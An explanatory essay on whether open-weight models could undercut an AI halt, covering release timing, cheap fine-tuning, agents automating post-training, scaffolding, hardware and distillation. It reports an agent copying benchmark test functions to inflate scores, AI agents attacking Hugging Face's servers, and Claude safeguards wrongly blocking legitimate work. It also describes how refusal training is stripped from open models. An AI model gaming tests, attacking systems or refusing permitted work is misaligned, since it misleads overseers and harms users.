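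Testers can narrow the gap by trying to improve a model, through fine-tuning or other changes, before its developer publishes it. Casper and colleagues call for more work on such tests. The tests can show the effects of known methods, but not of methods that haven't been invented yet.

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues find encouraging results from removing whole scientific subjects from the training data, which makes the missing knowledge harder to restore, but they say it is unclear whether this works for abilities closely tied to useful ones. The case for a halt is mostly about skill at AI research, which draws on programming and mathematics, and few developers would want to publish a model that lacked those.

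### Publishing now or waiting for better tests

A developer unsure about a model's latent capability could wait. Suppose it can either publish the weights now or spend a year improving the tests and publish only if the model passes. The following numbers are invented. Publishing brings 100 units of benefit over the model's life, 30 of them in the first year. There is some chance that the model is dangerous, meaning that people could later turn it into something that does 2,000 units of harm. After a year of work, the tests would catch a dangerous model 80% of the time.

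If the chance of danger is 5%, publishing now is worth 100 − 0.05 × 2,000 = 0. If the developer waits, it has a 96% chance of publishing and collecting the remaining 70 units, which includes a 1% chance that the model is dangerous and the tests miss it. Waiting is therefore worth 0.96 × 70 − 0.01 × 2,000, or about 47.

A closed developer can also offer the model as a service now and withdraw it if it later fails the tests. Suppose the service is as useful as open weights, a dangerous model does a tenth of its harm in the first year, and withdrawal prevents the rest.

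| Choice | Value at 5% chance of danger | Value at 1% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Publish weights now | 0 | 80 |
| Wait a year, publish if the model passes | 47 | 65 |
| Offer a service now, withdraw it if the model fails | 69 | 94 |

The service does best in both columns because the developer collects the first year's benefits without committing itself. Supporters of open weights would dispute the assumption that a service is just as useful, with some evidence. According to CBS News, when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack on its servers by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on Claude models misclassified some of the company's work as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead. Casper and colleagues also write that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

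For weights alone, the choice depends on the risk. Waiting is better than publishing now when

chance of danger × share caught × (harm − benefits left after the wait) > benefits lost by waiting

With these numbers, waiting is better if the chance of danger is above about 1.9%. Below that, the harm is too unlikely to justify the 30 units the developer would lose by waiting.

The loss from delay may well be higher than 30 units. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in a passage posted by Willison (2026) that companies recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. He was criticising government delays to commercial models, but open models probably lose value quickly too. If 70 of the 100 units came in the first year, the developer should wait only if the chance of danger exceeded about 4.4%. Offering a hosted service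 during the wait would reduce the loss. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, although it released the weights only weeks after the service.

The quality of the tests matters as much. If the year produced tests that caught only 30% of dangerous models, because the danger lay in methods nobody had invented yet, waiting at a 5% risk would be worth slightly less than publishing now. At a 10% risk, publishing now would be worth −100, waiting −72, and never publishing 0. Waiting is useful only if the developer expects to learn something. Otherwise, the developer must either publish or keep the weights private for good. Latent capability makes it harder to be confident that a year of testing will settle the matter.

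Real developers have no reliable figures to put into this calculation. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic benefits of open-weight models, and estimates of the harm vary widely. They recommend publishing an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that people can manage its risks, which places the burden of proof on the developer. That rule makes sense if the possible harm far exceeds the benefits, as halt advocates believe. Someone who expects at worst a small increase in scams would reasonably publish much sooner.

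### The reply that released models go out of date

Supporters of open release can reply that nobody needs to recall an obsolete model. Ball's point about frontier models helps them, since a model that competitors overtake within months also becomes less interesting to anyone hoping to do something new with it. LLaMA alarmed two senators in 2023, but the irreversibility of its leak hardly matters now that anyone can download far better models.

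In normal conditions, withdrawing an old open model would achieve little. People who want to improve an open model move to the newest one, so the old one gets less attention. Defenders can use stronger systems than an attacker who has the old model. Newer models also usually pose more of whatever danger the old one does.

All of this depends on a steady supply of better models, which a halt would cut off. If a halt had begun in early November 2026 and held, Kimi K3.1 Pro or something close to it would have remained the strongest open-weight model. Researchers and hobbyists would have kept working on it instead of moving on to its successors, and would have applied every new post-training method to it. The closed models used by defenders would also have stopped getting larger, although defenders could still have fixed vulnerable software and built better tools around their existing models.

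Smaller models trained under the cap might eventually overtake K3.1 Pro, but only through the kind of capability growth that the halt was meant to prevent.

A halt might also make some companies less willing to publish their weights and more careful to protect them, because a closed model that nobody could overtake would keep earning money for years. That would help with models still in private hands, but not with those already public.

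## Fine-tuning a released model

During a halt, outsiders could improve an open-weight model most directly through post-training, which they usually do in two stages. They train the model to imitate chosen examples, then have it practise on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Training on examples

Supervised fine-tuning begins with a set of prompts and an answer to each. A person or another model writes the answers, which include the working if the aim is better reasoning. Training then adjusts the weights as in pre-training, so that each token of the example answer becomes more probable. The adjustments reduce a quantity called the loss, which for each token is

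loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the example's token)

If the model gave that token a 10% chance, the loss is 2.3. At 60% it is 0.5.

Models learn most of their core knowledge in pre-training, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. Fine-tuning on a small, selected dataset mainly changes how the model uses that knowledge. A model that has only been pre-trained may respond to a question with more questions. After fine-tuning, it answers the question, follows the requested format and can work through a hard problem before giving a final answer.

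*NebulaExp-8B* (2026), a study of post-training methods, argues that the quality of the training text limits the result, because a model can learn only the behaviours that the text contains. Outsiders therefore need answers better than the model's own, usually from a stronger model. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion weights that learned from a small set of answers by a leading reasoning model and then solved competition mathematics problems nearly as well as its teacher.

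### Practice on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs a program that can mark the model's attempts, for instance by running its code against tests, but it doesn't need worked answers. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt's score is its mark minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, and a success earns one point and a failure none, the average is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 and each failure −0.25. After some rescaling, training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failures less so. Because the model produces the successful attempts itself, it can improve on the examples it started with.

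If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will succeed at least once in eight attempts only about 8% of the time, compared with about 83% for a model that solves it 20% of the time. This is a good reason to do supervised fine-tuning first, since it can raise the success rate enough for the model to learn from practice.

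The two stages can also have different effects on how well a model generalizes. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) covers models that combine language with data on DNA, RNA and proteins. Supervised fine-tuning made them better at the kinds of problem in the training set but worse at unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning restored the lost performance, provided the model already handled biological language well.

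Reinforcement learning works best where results are easy to grade, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to essays or business plans. Parts of AI research suit it well, because a program can measure whether code runs faster or a new model scores higher.

### Why post-training is cheap

The table below estimates how much computing each kind of training takes for a model with 32 billion active weights. It uses the same assumptions as the K2-Horizon estimate, including the K2 Team's 15.1 trillion tokens for pre-training.

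The sizes of the other two runs are invented. The supervised run makes five passes over 1,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each. In the reinforcement-learning run, the model makes sixteen attempts at each of 10,000 problems, using 5,000 tokens per attempt, and repeats this five times. This run takes eight FLOP per weight per token instead of six because the model has to generate the attempts as well as train on them.

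| Stage | Tokens | FLOP | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15.1 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 million | $4.9 million |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4 | $8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 billion | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 860 | $1,700 |

The reinforcement-learning figure is probably too low, since chips run further below their peak speed when a model writes one token at a time. The table also leaves out failed attempts and data preparation. Professional teams spend far more. DeepSeek, for example, spent $294,000 on the reinforcement-learning stage of R1, though R1 is a much larger model. A university or a medium-sized company could still afford that, and a cap that applied only to pre-training would not stop them.

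Fine-tuning costs less than pre-training almost entirely because it uses far fewer tokens. Pre-training has to teach the model language, facts and programming from scratch, and fine-tuning builds on the result. Outsiders can fine-tune a released model cheaply because someone else has already paid for pre-training, and often for the stronger model that wrote the training examples.

### From s1 to automated post-training

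The best-known early demonstration is *s1* (2025), whose researchers collected about 59,000 samples and selected 1,000 for training, taking account of difficulty and diversity. *Prompting Test-Time Scaling Is A Strong LLM Reasoning Data Augmentation* (2025) soon adapted the recipe to between 90 and 900 examples, made by rewording prompts in different ways. Its researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and calculated the loss only on the answers and their working.

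These results have become weaker evidence for the halt argument. In early 2025 few open models reasoned at length, so fine-tuning on a small set of examples could bring out a large latent ability. Moonshot and other developers now do this training, and much more, before release, so someone who downloads Kimi K3 in 2026 cannot get the same gain by repeating it.

Since then, AI agents have begun doing post-training, which reduces the need for skilled people. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a freshly pre-trained model, one test to improve it on, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100 chip. The agents received no starter code or training data and chose their own methods. The benchmark pairs each of four open-weight models, with between 1.7 and about 4 billion weights, with each of seven tests, making 28 combinations. The tests cover school and competition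 mathematics, science, programming, tool use, creative writing and health advice. Chip time cost at most about $30 per combination.

In one run, the agent, Claude Opus 4.5, had to improve Google's Gemma 3 at writing short programs. It searched the web for a set of programming exercises, filtered out any that resembled the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. That training run reached 38% before it timed out. The agent cut the set to 20,000 examples, trained again, and finished with a third training run on 30,000. The score rose from 0 to 37.3% in nine hours and twenty minutes, and the agent's own fees came to $4.62.

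### How to read the PostTrainBench scores

The overall score is a weighted average, in which

weight of a test ∝ 1 ÷ (score of the developers' own release − score of the untrained model)

This makes a point worth more on tests where the developers' post-training gained little. It also means that an agent's total score is the share of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' releases that it closed, on average across the seven tests. The untrained models average 7.5% and the releases 51.1%, a gap of 43.6 points.

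In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, closing 36% of the gap to the developers' scores. But the untrained models scored 18.1% when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, so much of the early progress was in following the expected format. On a multiple-choice science test, the untrained models scored 8.5%, well below the 25% that random guessing would give. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by fixing such problems, but thought that approaching the developers' scores would probably take distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods.

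The agents mostly used supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, with a simple check of the answer as the reward. Sonnet 4.6 used it on a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%.

Later systems passed 30% within months. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Alibaba and elsewhere, describes a system in which one agent proposes a change to the training method, a second carries it out and a third judges the effect. Each round alters only one component, so the agents can tell which change helped. The system scored 39.0% with Z.ai's model GLM-5.2, compared with 31.7% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

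In August 2026 the start-up Intology reported that Locus, its software for automating research, scored 44.7% on PostTrainBench when running on Claude Opus 5. Jack Clark, in issue 468 of his AI research newsletter *Import AI*, gives 34.1% for Opus 5 without Locus and 41.8% for Claude Fable 5. According to Intology, the PostTrainBench team verified the Locus result and checked for cheating.

| System | Score | Share of the gap closed |
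|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 7.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 6% |
| Untrained models with examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 36.2% | 66% |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% | 79% |
| Locus with Claude Opus 5 | 44.7% | 85% |
| Developers' own releases | 51.1% | 100% |

Cheating could inflate some of these scores. In the March study, Opus 4.6 was the best agent but also the one flagged most often, with 12 flags for contaminated training data in 84 runs. In one case it copied functions from the test and renamed them without changing the code. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, but an AI model did the flagging, and Rank and colleagues accept that it may have missed some cases.

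More fundamentally, these agents are mostly catching up with work the developers have already done. The open models that people use normally include their developers' post-training, so closing 85% of the gap does not give the public a better model than it had before. The case for a halt requires evidence that outsiders can go beyond the official release.

PostTrainBench has some evidence of this on narrow skills. One agent trained Gemma 3 to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, against 67% for Google's release. Hugging Face had already trained SmolLM3 for tool use, but an agent reached 91% with the model, against 84% for the official version. A Gemma 3 model trained by an agent also narrowly beat Google's on the science test, 33% to 31%. Rank and colleagues point out that Google trained one model for many purposes, while the agent trained for a single test and produced a less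 general model. TrainExplorer shows the same pattern. On average it beat the official models at function calling, 92% to 85%, but fell short on the other six tests, including competition mathematics, where it scored 11% against their 29%.

The models in these tests are also very small. Kimi K3 is roughly 700 times the size of the largest one and would not fit on a single H100. These scores don't show how much an agent would add to a model of that size, though trying would clearly cost much more.

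The agents' own scores may be the most worrying figures for advocates of a halt. Kimi K3, whose weights are public, scored 32.0% when it ran in Claude Code, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.9% in the same tool. Outsiders could therefore use one open model to post-train another, and no company could cut them off. Published research also helps agents do this work. TrainExplorer draws on a library of more than 300 papers about training methods, and its score on the smallest model fell from 37.8% to 32.5% when the researchers removed the planning stage that uses the library.

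### What more computation added

Rank and colleagues found that agents scored higher with more time, up to a point. After one hour they averaged 10 to 12%. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. Given twenty hours, agents often quit before using ten.

Intology tested a larger compute budget in a variant called PostTrainBench+. Locus scored 51.6% using over 4,000 H100 hours, according to Clark. That is at least fourteen times the standard benchmark's maximum of 280 hours across all 28 combinations, and it would cost at least $10,000 to $12,000 at the prices Rank and colleagues assume. On the same variant, Opus 4.8 scored 44.3% and GLM-5.2 scored 42.7%. Both scores were about eleven points higher than in TrainExplorer's ten-hour tests, but different groups produced the two sets of results, so they may not be strictly comparable.

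Clark calls 51.6% a win over the human baseline, but Intology claims only that the models Locus trained "collectively" beat the official release of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the four. This suggests that Locus made several specialised models, whereas Alibaba's team released one model to do everything. The result does show that agents can now use a larger budget, though even this budget is small compared with pre-training. At a third of peak speed, 4,000 hours is about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pre-training Qwen3-1.7B would have taken about thirty times as much if Alibaba had used as many tokens as the K2 Team.

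Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, expects an agent to pass 51.1% on the standard benchmark before the end of 2026. He takes the ten-point difference between Opus 5 with and without Locus as a sign that people are not yet getting the most out of current systems. His company has a commercial interest in this kind of automation, but the difference is visible in the scores.

### Products built on other companies' models

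A benchmark result may not carry over to a commercial product. The best-documented product is Composer 2, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5 through further pre-training and post-training. It is good evidence that a company can build a specialised model on weights it did not train, but weaker evidence of what a hobbyist could do with fine-tuning alone.

Intology's Locus also developed and trained a language model for a commercial customer, Bubble, whose own customers build apps without writing code. Clark reports that the model runs in production with about 2.8 times fewer errors than before, responds 5.4 times faster and costs 105 times less. He does not say which model Intology started from, if any, or how much computation it used. The case shows that automated training can produce a cheap, useful model for one job, which is far from raising general capability.

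Narrow gains from fine-tuning matter to a halt when they make a model better at AI research. A model that got much better at writing training code and worse at everything else would still help people outside the halt develop AI.

### Removing safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. People who hold the weights can undo that training. This is far easier than making a model more capable, because the knowledge is already in the model and only the refusals have to be removed.

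In May 2026, the Financial Times and the safety company Alice tested whether the safeguards on open-weight models could be removed. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times article, says the journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. The maker of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Google replied that the problem affects all open models and that it tests its own thoroughly before launch.

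This finding is serious for misuse, since criminals no longer need much skill. It matters less directly for a halt, because an altered Llama 3.3 is no better at AI research than the original. But developers might one day train models to refuse to help build more capable AI, and people could presumably remove that refusal too.

Tests before release sometimes measure the effect of removing a model's refusals but not the effect of training it to be better at dangerous tasks. The start-up Thinking Machines trained versions of its open model Inkling to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and cyberattack tasks. According to Clark, the company found that these versions gave no help beyond what existing open models already give. This is reassuring about removing refusals, but it does not show what someone could achieve by training Inkling to be better at those tasks.

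In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe how OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned gpt-oss to carry out malicious tasks before deciding to publish it in 2025. OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard changes with every release, and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

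A test that compares a new model with existing ones also suits the halt argument poorly, because each release in a series could add only a little while the series as a whole made the best public model much more capable.

### Filtering training data and resisting later tuning

Some researchers try to prevent these changes instead of testing for them. One approach is to filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data, because developers find it hard to remove knowledge once a model has learned it. Casper and colleagues report that filtered models resist attempts to teach them harmful behaviour from a small number of examples. One filter needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

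Filtering training data works best on whole scientific fields. In two studies that Casper and colleagues cite, it greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. It does not give lasting protection on niche scientific topics or simpler tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Even on larger subjects, the details of the filtering seem to matter. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss, but a later study found one version of filtering ineffective on that model. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to know why the results differ. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without dangerous knowledge could be "naive" and fail to notice when someone was using it for harm.

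The other approach acts on the model during or after training. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the weights hard to push towards harmful behaviour later, and unlearning is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from the model. Özcan and colleagues report that critics say these methods either weaken useful abilities or fail against determined attempts to get round them, but they think it is much too early to give up on them. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome.

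Raising the cost of fine-tuning can deter people with small budgets. If a method made the $8 run in the table above a thousand times more expensive, many scammers and hobbyists would give up. But $8,000 would hardly deter a company trying to get round a halt, because its alternative would be to spend millions on pre-training and hide it from inspectors. Protection that stops most criminals could therefore be nearly useless against the outsiders who matter most to a halt.

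General improvement is also harder to single out than misuse. A developer can filter much of the dangerous biology out of a model's training data, but few would filter out the mathematics and programming that AI research draws on. Tamper resistance has a similar problem, because it must distinguish harmful tuning from harmless tuning. A training run that makes a model better at writing code looks like any customer's run, since it uses public exercises and a program that checks the answers.

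If anyone found a reliable way, a developer could make its weights resist all tuning. But businesses want open weights partly so they can adapt them, as July's open letter argued, and most would choose a model they could change. Laws could require every developer to build in this resistance, but Chinese companies publish the strongest open models and would have to agree.

Thinking Machines has suggested releasing a model in steps, which may be more useful here than either kind of protection. The company would first offer the model as a service, then perhaps let customers fine-tune it on the company's servers, and publish the weights only after that. During the second step, it could see how far outsiders managed to improve the model, including at AI research, while it could still stop them. This evidence would bear directly on the risk of releasing the weights, though it would cover only the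 methods known at the time.

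## Scaffolding and extra computing at run time

Outsiders can also get better results from a released model without training it, by improving the software around it or using more computing on each task.

A model by itself only turns text into more text. It cannot open files, run programs, or retain information from one exchange to the next. Scaffolding, also called a harness, is software that adds these abilities. An agent is a model that scaffolding runs in a loop.

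### One agent loop

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. The agent can run the original to see what it does. A typical loop goes like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, some instructions and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command.
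2. The model replies with a request, for example to run the original program on a particular input.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the record of the work so far.
4. The scaffold sends the whole record back to the model, which asks for its next action. Over many rounds, the model writes code, runs it and compares the results with the original's.
5. If the record becomes too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold drops old messages or has the model summarise them.
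6. The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit, which Hu and colleagues set at 300 rounds and six hours.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 142 rounds per program on average with a scaffold that offers little more than a command line. It wrote only 91,000 tokens per program but read about 10 million, because the scaffold resends the record every round.

### Tools, memory, planning and extra copies

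Hu and colleagues then added components to the simple scaffold one at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started at 45.1%. Purpose-built tools for finding, reading and editing files added 3.5 points. A planning tool that keeps a short to-do list in front of the model added only a little.

Subagents are extra copies of the model that each start with a fresh record, do a limited job and report back to the main copy. Three specialised subagents together raised the score by 4.5 points. They studied the original program, compared the two programs' behaviour and reviewed the final submission. Subagents with general roles, such as architecture and code writing, lowered the score.

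Shortening the memory record cut the tokens the model had to read by 77% but lowered the score by 3.9 points, probably because the agent lost details it needed later. All the components together raised the score to 51.4%.

A good scaffold can also keep a model from stopping too early. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran a Gemma model with about 2 billion weights on a set of practical tasks. With three existing scaffolds, 53 of its 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although each was allowed at least ninety. Wang and Huang's own scaffold checks the files the model has produced and doesn't let it finish if the checks fail. The model scored 0.82 with this scaffold and 0.27 with the best of the others. Wang and Huang built the winning scaffold, so an independent comparison might find a smaller difference. Their scaffold mostly makes a small model do things that larger models already do,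 so it does little to improve the best public models.

### Many attempts and a check

Someone with spare computing can also let the model try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.5% chance of solving the problem in 50 attempts and a 39% chance in 5,000. The hard part is then finding the correct answer among thousands of wrong ones.

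In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tried this on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b wrote up to 5,000 programs for each part of each problem. It also wrote test inputs, and software grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. The model then compared programs from different groups in a tournament, and the system submitted programs from the groups with the most wins, up to the human contestants' limit of 50 per problem.

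With 50 attempts per part, the system scored 332 points out of 600. With 5,000, a hundred times as many, it scored 447, which is about a third more and enough for a gold medal. The check was essential, since choosing at random from the 5,000 programs scored only 300. The model mattered too, because none of the other three open models that Samadi and colleagues tried could have reached gold with 5,000 attempts, even with unlimited submissions.

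Like reinforcement learning, this method works best on problems whose answers a program can check. It is much less useful when testing an idea requires a long experiment.

### How much the software changes a score

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness it ran in. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published the results in September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

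Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The gap remains when the settings match:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

The better harness also cost less to run at every setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the likely reason, based on results from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

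This is one benchmark, and its games reward a good memory. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, which the Standard harness removes. The gap probably reflects ability Astra already had more than new ability. It still matters for release decisions, because a tester who used only the Standard harness would have badly underestimated the model. People who run an open-weight model can see all its reasoning and keep as much of it as they like.

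ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup that let it run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote its own route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols. A capable model can build part of its own scaffolding, so its user needs less skill.

Comparisons on open-weight models show smaller effects. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the scaffold shifted the score of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by up to 15%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11%. In Hu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on ProgramBench rose from 45.1% with the simple scaffold to 52.8% with Claude Code. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bug fixes, the model scored 33.7% with the simple scaffold and 34.3% with OpenCode, a full commercial-style product.

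Hu and colleagues think bug fixing follows a fairly fixed routine that strong models already know, whereas writing a whole program leaves more for the scaffold to organise. On ProgramBench, only the newest models gained consistently from the more complex scaffold. If that pattern holds, outsiders will gain more from scaffolding on long tasks with each stronger open release.

The evidence closest to the halt argument shows smaller effects from scaffolding. *Beyond Final Scores*, a 2026 evaluation of agents on long AI research and development tasks, compared three scaffolds on Kimi K2.7 Code and two closed models. It reports that each model's best score from three runs differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds. Kimi's average score varied more, by up to 0.055, so the choice of scaffold mainly affected how consistent its results were.

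These studies mostly compare one working scaffold with another, so they leave out the larger step from a bare model to an agent with tools. They also cannot measure scaffolds that nobody has written yet. But they give little evidence that switching between today's scaffolds would make a strong open model much more capable.

### Why a training cap does not cover this

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and no step in the agent loop does that. Their definition of frontier methods excludes prompting for the same reason. A thousand agents could work for a year on a public model without using any of the FLOP the draft treaty allows for training.

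MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists as a weakness of FLOP limits that nobody knows exactly how computing at inference time affects performance. In their notes on the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues say that a research ban would have to cover advances in inference algorithms, since those can also make AI more capable. The treaty's technical body would decide whether the ban covered a new scaffold. A ban could discourage universities and companies from publishing better scaffolds, but it would be much harder to enforce against a programmer working alone, because scaffolding is ordinary software.

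Scher and colleagues think that if a model were dangerous simply to run, more invasive controls on inference would be necessary. Those controls would also be harder to verify. They consider it much easier to check whether anyone is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence.

They suggest, for example, that inspectors could require slow cables in a data centre, because chips need much faster connections for training than for inference. The owner could then run models there, including in agent loops, but not train large ones.

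As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much through inference. They expected monitoring to become harder as capabilities grew. When people run downloaded weights, no company can monitor their use, so governments would have to monitor the machines or the work people do with them.

### The hardware needed to run a large model

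Someone who has an open model's weights still needs chips to run it, and for the largest models this is a real obstacle. Even in compressed form, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least ten data-centre chips just to hold its weights. Such chips usually come in servers of eight, so the user would need two servers, or 16 chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Assuming these chips cost the same and rent for $2 an hour each, the user could buy all 16 for about $500,000 or rent them for $32 an hour.

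A thousand agents need more chips, but far fewer than a thousand times as many, because they can share a copy of the model. The number depends on how many tokens they read and write:

chips = tokens per hour × 2 × active weights ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of the peak reached × 3,600)

Suppose each agent finishes one task an hour and uses as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did on ProgramBench. That model's context averaged about 71,000 tokens during a task, so if it grew steadily it would have reached about 142,000 by the end. Suppose also that the servers cache the earlier context and process each token only once. The thousand agents would then read 142 million new tokens an hour and write 91 million.

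The other assumptions are that K3.1 Pro has the same 104 billion active weights as K3, and that the chips have an H100's peak speed but reach only a third of it when reading and 5% when writing. Writing is slower because the model produces one token at a time. With these assumptions, reading takes about 25 chips and writing about 107.

| | One user | A thousand agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16 | about 130 |
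| Price to buy | $500,000 | $4.1 million |
| Rent per hour | $32 | $260 |
| Rent per user or agent per hour | $32 | $0.26 |

This is a rough estimate. If the chips reached only 1% of their peak when writing, the agents would need about 560 chips. If the servers processed the whole record again in every round, the agents would need about 1,900. The calculation also assumes that the agents' stored records fit in the remaining memory, and it leaves out the ordinary computers that run the agents' code.

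Even so, the hardware limit constrains individuals much more than organisations. Few hobbyists can spend half a million dollars on a machine, but a company or a government could afford either installation, and today anyone with a modest budget can rent one by the hour. The cluster for a thousand agents would far exceed the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft. But the draft lets people run old models on monitored chips, so inspectors would also need to know what the agents were working on.

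Better scaffolding can also reduce the number of chips people need. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models on 50 programming tasks with three scaffolds. Each model's success rate varied by at most eight percentage points, but the tokens used per solved task varied by up to a factor of 40. On tests of scientific computing, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that a specialised scaffold sometimes matched a general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Not every task will allow savings that large, since some scaffolds are wasteful to begin with.

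Many uses do not need the largest model either. Compressed to half a byte per weight, gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on a single H100. It needed thousands of attempts per problem to win its olympiad gold medal, but a user with enough time could run them one after another on that chip.

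## Distributed improvement and the reach of a licence

Different groups can build on each other's improvements to an open-weight model. One group can fine-tune it and publish the result, and another can start from that version or use its answers to train a smaller model. The third premise of the argument against open release is that rules on large training runs do not cover later improvements. Shared work makes this more plausible, because each contributor may do far too little training to need a licence.

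### How small contributions add up

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models, made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. The smaller models combine pre-training that Alibaba and Meta paid for with reasoning that DeepSeek developed, although Alibaba and Meta contributed only by publishing their weights.

This was distillation. A model that learns from another's written answers sees one chosen token at a time. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can use more, because the teacher gives a probability to every possible next token. The student then tries to reduce

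loss = −Σ (teacher's probability for a token) × ln(student's probability for it)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the teacher gives "car" 60% and "truck" 30%, the student learns from a single example that "truck" is a reasonable choice. From written answers alone, it would need many examples to learn the same thing. A company that runs a closed model can hide these probabilities and cut off customers it suspects of distillation. Nobody can do that to people who have downloaded the teacher.

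Distillation mostly spreads existing abilities to other models. A student model rarely does much better than its teacher on the tasks it copied, so distilling one public model into another gives people cheaper models but does not raise the best public score. Distilling a stronger closed model can raise that score, and Amodei complained about this.

People can also merge models that descend from the same original by adding up the changes each group made:

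merged weights = original + (version A − original) + (version B − original)

Merging two specialised versions of a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about 10¹³ FLOP, which is negligible compared with any training run. But the two sets of changes can interfere with each other, and the merged model is often worse at each skill than the version specialised in it.

Training data, tests and programs that mark answers spread in the same way. A good set of checkable problems helps everyone who trains a model on it.

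None of this guarantees steady progress. Groups repeat one another's work, and training for one skill can damage another.

### Training one model over the internet

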